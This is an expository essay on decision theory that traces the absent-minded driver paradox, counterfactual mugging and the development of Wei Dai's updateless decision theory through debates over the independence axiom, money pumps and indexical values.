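Economists had studied a problem of this kind twelve years before Dai's post. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the second exit from the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

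If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. As in the vaccine game without button C, randomising separately each time does better than any fixed choice, but a single coin toss in the bar could not. Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless assume that the driver's preferences over final outcomes satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. The expected payoff is quadratic in p because his rule applies twice on one trip.

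The puzzle starts when he reaches an intersection. Under his plan he always meets the first one and meets the second on two trips out of three, so it seems natural to give the first a probability of 3/5. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, he will maximise

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing new, yet he wants to change his plan. If he drove by the new rule from the start, he would average only 1. The calculation counts the second intersection twice, once on its own and once as part of the trip from the first. Somebody in Sleeping Beauty's position makes a similar mistake if she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and also counts both of her bets on tails.

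In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox. The driver can decide only what to do at the intersection where he is, so he should treat his choice at the other one as fixed. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

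This gives a location probability the instrumental meaning that Dai asked for. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider forming the driver's beliefs by dividing each trip's probability equally among the intersections it includes. The first intersection then has a probability of 2/3, which makes exiting worth 1.33 and continuing worth 1.67, so he would depart from the best plan. The probability 3/5 is right for this method of deciding, but another method might need a different probability or none at all.

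Gilboa argued in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, much as cousin_it did, that such problems should be reformulated so that nobody faces the same decision twice on one path. This turns the driver into two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this game has an extra solution, in which one agent exits and the other continues. It is worth 2 on average, which no single driver can achieve. They also asked why a driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. CDT and EDT differ on the same question in the vaccine game. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox.

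Dai's point about physical interaction had precedents. Piccione and Rubinstein had suggested that one way to resolve the driver's paradox was to stop maximising expected utility over locations when your own action affects how likely you are to be at each. They explained that in the standard theory a state of the world doesn't depend on what you do, but "being at the second intersection" depends on what you did at the first. They also credit the mathematician John Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if you might face the same decision twice without knowing it. Isbell had interpreted forgetful decision makers as organisations whose agents share interests but act at different times, which is close to a pair of copies with a common goal. But neither Isbell's result nor the driver's paradox was framed as a problem for the independence axiom,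 so Dai's search terms would have missed them.

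## From copies to possible worlds, and to updateless decision theory

Most of the replies to *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* tried to explain Dai's problem away, but Vladimir Nesov thought it was bigger than Dai had realised. He wrote in the comments that independence fails for every kind of uncertainty, including ordinary uncertainty, where Dai had assumed it was safe because only one world is actual. Nesov's reason was that "possible worlds can trade with each other". He considered the axiom an approximation that works only until somebody can reason well enough about what would have happened otherwise.

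### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov had described the case behind this claim earlier in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict your decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

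Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs you $100. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. Nesov asks whether you should pay even without such a contract.

A commenter on Dai's post said no: "You can't gain money in another branch by giving up the $100." Paying doesn't cause a gain in the other branch, as Nesov already grants when he describes the game. But Omega's prediction connects the two worlds, and that prediction depends on how you make decisions. Another commenter thought it best to commit to paying before the toss if you can, but to keep the $100 once you have seen tails.

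Nesov answered that a plan made before the toss could include, as an instruction for tails, anything you could decide afterward. So planning ahead is no worse than deciding later, judged by the odds you started with. But it doesn't follow that you should still use those odds once you have seen tails, which is the point in dispute. The commenter replied with two tasks, each of which is to write a program that prints 0 or 1. In the first, printing 1 loses you $100. In the second, printing 1 is equally likely to lose you $100 or win you $10,000. The best choice is to print 0 in the first task and 1 in the second, and the commenter didn't see why a single program had to be best for both. Nesov said his theory was still a work in progress.

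Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the starting odds of meeting Omega. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

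### Choosing a whole strategy

To show how worlds could trade, Nesov described a coin toss that decides which of two agents, A or B, comes to exist. Whichever agent exists can produce either 10 units of what it wants or 15 units of what the other wants. Before the toss, the expected amount of what each agent wants is 5 units if both would serve themselves and 7.5 if both would serve each other.

A reader objected that A can't do anything for B in a world where B doesn't exist. Nesov replied that people care about worlds they are absent from. He said nobody would accept a penny a day for life in exchange for everyone else being tortured after their death. The reader came to agree with him. Another reader was not persuaded, because the case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both are better off if they both cooperate than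 if they both betray. Nesov hadn't explained what would make A and B cooperate. He had only assumed that each could tell whether the other would keep the bargain.

Dai asked what kind of decision theory could handle such cases. Nesov proposed that an agent should make one decision, about its whole strategy, and let its individual actions follow from that. Indexical uncertainty then becomes a constraint on the strategy, which must prescribe the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. Nesov also thought this approach had a property Dai's post hadn't mentioned, reflective consistency, which means roughly that an agent using the approach wouldn't want to replace it.

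It is less clear that counterfactual mugging violates the independence axiom itself. The axiom applies to two lotteries that share a third outcome C, but here paying on tails changes what you get on heads. Someone who pays has an even chance of losing $100 or winning $10,000, and someone who refuses gets nothing either way. You can prefer the first lottery without violating the axiom. The method of valuing a choice in each world separately does fail, as it did in the memory-loss game with buttons X and Y. A real violation would need a preferential interaction between worlds, where you want something in one world because of what happens in another.

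### The astronaut and the philosopher

Adam Elga had thought of such a preference. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each on its own branch of the universe. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational person who believes this will still use the branches' weights as probabilities and maximise the weighted average of utility. In a comment under the blog post *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, a reader recalls a counterexample that Elga gave at an Oxford seminar. You might prefer being an astronaut to being a philosopher, but most want to be an astronaut on one branch and a philosopher on another.

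This has the same structure as the vaccine game, with branches in place of rooms. No average of separate values can rank the mixture first. And if all the branches are real, you can't object that only one of them is actual.

As the commenter understands him, Wallace would call Elga's wish incoherent, because he thinks you only count as wanting something if some physically possible process could satisfy the want. This rules out, for example, wanting to date someone with an odd number of molecules in their body. But Elga's wish seems to pass this test. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, you could get the mixture you wanted by letting a quantum measurement choose your career. The blog post argues in general terms for Elga's side, saying that people can value entire histories, including what happens on branches where they don't exist.

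Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes the question of how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, along with indexical uncertainty.

### What the August 2009 theory kept

Dai set out his theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, about two months after his exchange with Nesov. In it, an agent is a program S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and perceptions, and returns a decision Y. A possible world is a larger program that runs S. If a world runs S twice on the same input, both runs return the same Y, so the agent decides for all its indistinguishable copies at once and doesn't need to assign a probability to being any one of them.

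Let E₁ be the complete history of the first world, E₂ that of the second, and so on. The agent's utility function U gives a number to the whole vector ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩. If what the agent wants in each world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, Dai says, its preferences split into a probability for each world and a utility for each history:

U(E₁, E₂, …) = p₁u(E₁) + p₂u(E₂) + …

This condition is the independence axiom applied to possible worlds. Without it, U might not split this way, and then "the probability of world 1" has no separate role, just as the probability of being the original has none in the vaccine game.

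The agent never discards a world because of what it observes. It can ignore worlds that its choice doesn't affect, but it doesn't set their probabilities to zero. Dai shows that an agent like this can still get the results of ordinary learning. In his example, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and it scores better the more probability it gives to the actual colour. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, so 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, which is also what an agent that updated on each draw would do.

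In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays. With the usual payoffs, paying costs $50 on average. It raises the expected winnings by more than that if it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to have predicted payment.

Dai still used expected utility to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. For example, an agent may know a program's full text and still be unable to work out what the program will do. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that assigns, for each possible output Y, a probability to every vector of histories. The agent then returns the Y with the highest expected value of U. This calculation satisfies the independence axiom, now applied to lotteries over whole vectors. Dai called it a "temporary placeholder" until somebody worked out how to handle mathematical uncertainty.

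### The numbered copies

In February 2010, Dai corrected the theory in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. In his counterexample, two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Each copy knows its number, so the two have different inputs and could give different outputs.

In the August theory, the agent looks for the best output for the input it has received. Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on input 1, but that depends on what S returns on input 2, which copy 2 is working out in the same way. Neither copy has more reason than the other to choose A, so A and B look equally good to both. If both break the tie alphabetically, they choose A and get nothing.

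Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best policy overall. In the corrected version, the agent looks for the best policy first. Of the four possible policies, two pay $10 to each copy: "A if I'm number 1, B if I'm number 2" and the reverse. Neither copy uses its own number in this search, so both arrive at the same policy, and only then does each check its number to see what to do. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

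EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where f is a complete rule from inputs to outputs, E is a vector of histories, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f.

One commenter disputed that the August version was broken, showing that it could win the $20 if its mathematical intuition made copy 1 expect B from copy 2, and copy 2 expect A from copy 1. Another called this cheating, because it builds the answer into the agent. They could disagree because Dai had never specified where the mathematical intuition's probabilities come from.

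### Apples and oranges

In October 2009, between these two versions, Dai asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* why human preferences divide into beliefs and values. Those preferences seemed to satisfy independence, at least roughly, and he didn't know why.

In the comments, he gave an example of a preference that expected utility theory forbids and UDT allows. You may take one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin that has already landed. To rule out a taste for variety, Dai later added that the universe ends as soon as you eat. He said that an expected utility maximiser has no reason to pay for the opaque box, but a UDT agent might, because it might want an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other.

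Dai then noticed that his example was wrong. You could prefer apples if the coin landed heads and oranges if it landed tails, and an opaque box that matched those tastes would be worth more to you than either transparent one. This doesn't violate independence. The axiom does rule out preferring both kinds of opaque box, "apple on heads, orange on tails" and the reverse, to both transparent boxes. Each pair of boxes, opaque or transparent, offers one apple and one orange on heads and the same on tails. If each fruit has its own value in each world, the two pairs have the same total value, so the boxes in one pair can't both be worth more than both boxes in the other.

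### Money pumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised the standard objection that people who violate independence become money pumps, meaning someone could take their money by offering a series of trades they would accept. Dai replied that being a money pump requires circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences can violate independence without being circular.

That reply is mistaken under Gustafsson's definition of a money pump as anyone who knowingly ends up paying for what they could have kept for free. Suppose you prefer a certain $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. These preferences aren't circular, but they violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed in.

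You hold a ticket that gives you a 2/3 chance of reaching a final round, where you have an even chance of winning $3 million. A dealer tells you that if you reach the final round, he will offer you a guaranteed $1 million in place of the gamble. He will go away if you pay him a dollar now. You know that you would accept the million, which would turn your ticket into a 2/3 chance of $1 million, and you like that less than the 1/3 chance of $3 million you have now. So you pay the dollar. But you could have kept the ticket for free by refusing to pay and then turning down the million.

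The argument goes back to the economist Peter Hammond. *On The Independence Axiom* presents his 1988 result as showing that two conditions together imply independence. Dynamic consistency requires you to carry out the plans you make. Consequentialism, in this technical sense, requires your choice at each point to depend only on what can still happen. You can violate independence without being exploited by the dealer if you give up consequentialism, as Edward McClennen does in his theory of resolute choice. A resolute chooser picks the best plan for the whole sequence and sticks to it, so he refuses the dealer's first offer and, if he reaches the final round, the second.

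Gustafsson objects that when the second offer comes, the resolute chooser would rather have the million. If he turns it down anyway, he acts against his preference, which is irrational. If making the plan has changed his preference, he avoids the problem by giving up the preferences he was supposed to be defending. It also doesn't help if he values sticking to the plan for its own sake, because the reason for the plan was the chance of missing the final round, and that chance has gone.

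*On The Independence Axiom* replies in the comments that this objection only works against someone whose preferences concern what is still possible. Someone who has always cared about the whole course of events neither changes their preferences nor acts against them. The disagreement is over Gustafsson's assumption that the parts of a decision problem you can no longer reach have no bearing on what it is rational to do now. A UDT agent rejects this assumption whenever it pays Omega for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads. The objection has much more force against someone who cares only about the money they actually end up with.

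### Does UDT violate the axiom?

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in decision theory, argued in a 2022 comment that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for it assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about worlds where you would have observed something else. An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, so Garrabrant thought the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon utility theory. Such an agent could rank lotteries in a way that violates independence, work out which lottery each policy leads to, and adopt the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

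The assumption he describes appears in Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of the axiom. She imagines a perfect reasoner choosing among complete plans for every situation. If one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive to you, and the other would make it no less attractive, then you should already find it more attractive. This plausible-sounding principle assumes that how attractive a plan is after one result doesn't depend on what the plan does after the other, which someone with Elga's wish would deny.

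*On The Independence Axiom* revived Garrabrant's argument in March 2026. One reader replied that UDT only seems to violate the axiom, and that a UDT agent "still obeys independence when choosing a policy". The agent has an ordinary numerical utility function, though not over the things that CDT would evaluate.

The two sides apply the axiom to different things. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to getting different fruits on heads and tails and 0 to getting the same fruit on both. He violates independence across possible worlds. But if he can't work out which fruits a complicated program will put in the boxes, Dai's formula has him average these values, weighted by probability, so he obeys the axiom when he ranks gambles over whole vectors. A UDT agent who only wants money can obey it at both levels and still pay Omega. UDT therefore allows violations between worlds but doesn't require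 them, and Dai's formulation forbids them under logical uncertainty.

Dai joined the 2026 discussion. The post had asked what happens if we drop independence, and he replied that UDT came partly from asking this. He said his 2009 post had pointed out that indexical uncertainty doesn't satisfy the axiom, and that Nesov's comment had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. He didn't mention his 2024 concession that the vaccine game may be evidence against CDT instead. On the placeholder, he said the problem of how to handle mathematical uncertainty was still open as far as he knew.

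### Values that depend on who you are

UDT has the agent evaluate whole worlds, so it doesn't need probabilities of being a particular copy. This is a problem for people who want things for themselves in particular. Suppose someone is about to copy you and number the copies, and copy 1 can then give up $10 so that copy 2 gets $15. Before you know your number, you would want copy 1 to pay, because you have an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $15. Once you see that you are copy 1, you may well want to keep your $10.

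This second preference is an indexical value, since what you want depends on which copy you turn out to be. A UDT agent can't have such values. It may care more about copy 1 than about copy 2, but the weights have to stay the same whatever number it sees. Dai later wrote that humans seem to have indexical values and that what to do about them is a big open problem in decision theory. He didn't think returning to CDT would solve it, because anyone who could modify themselves would have an incentive to give up both CDT and their indexical values.
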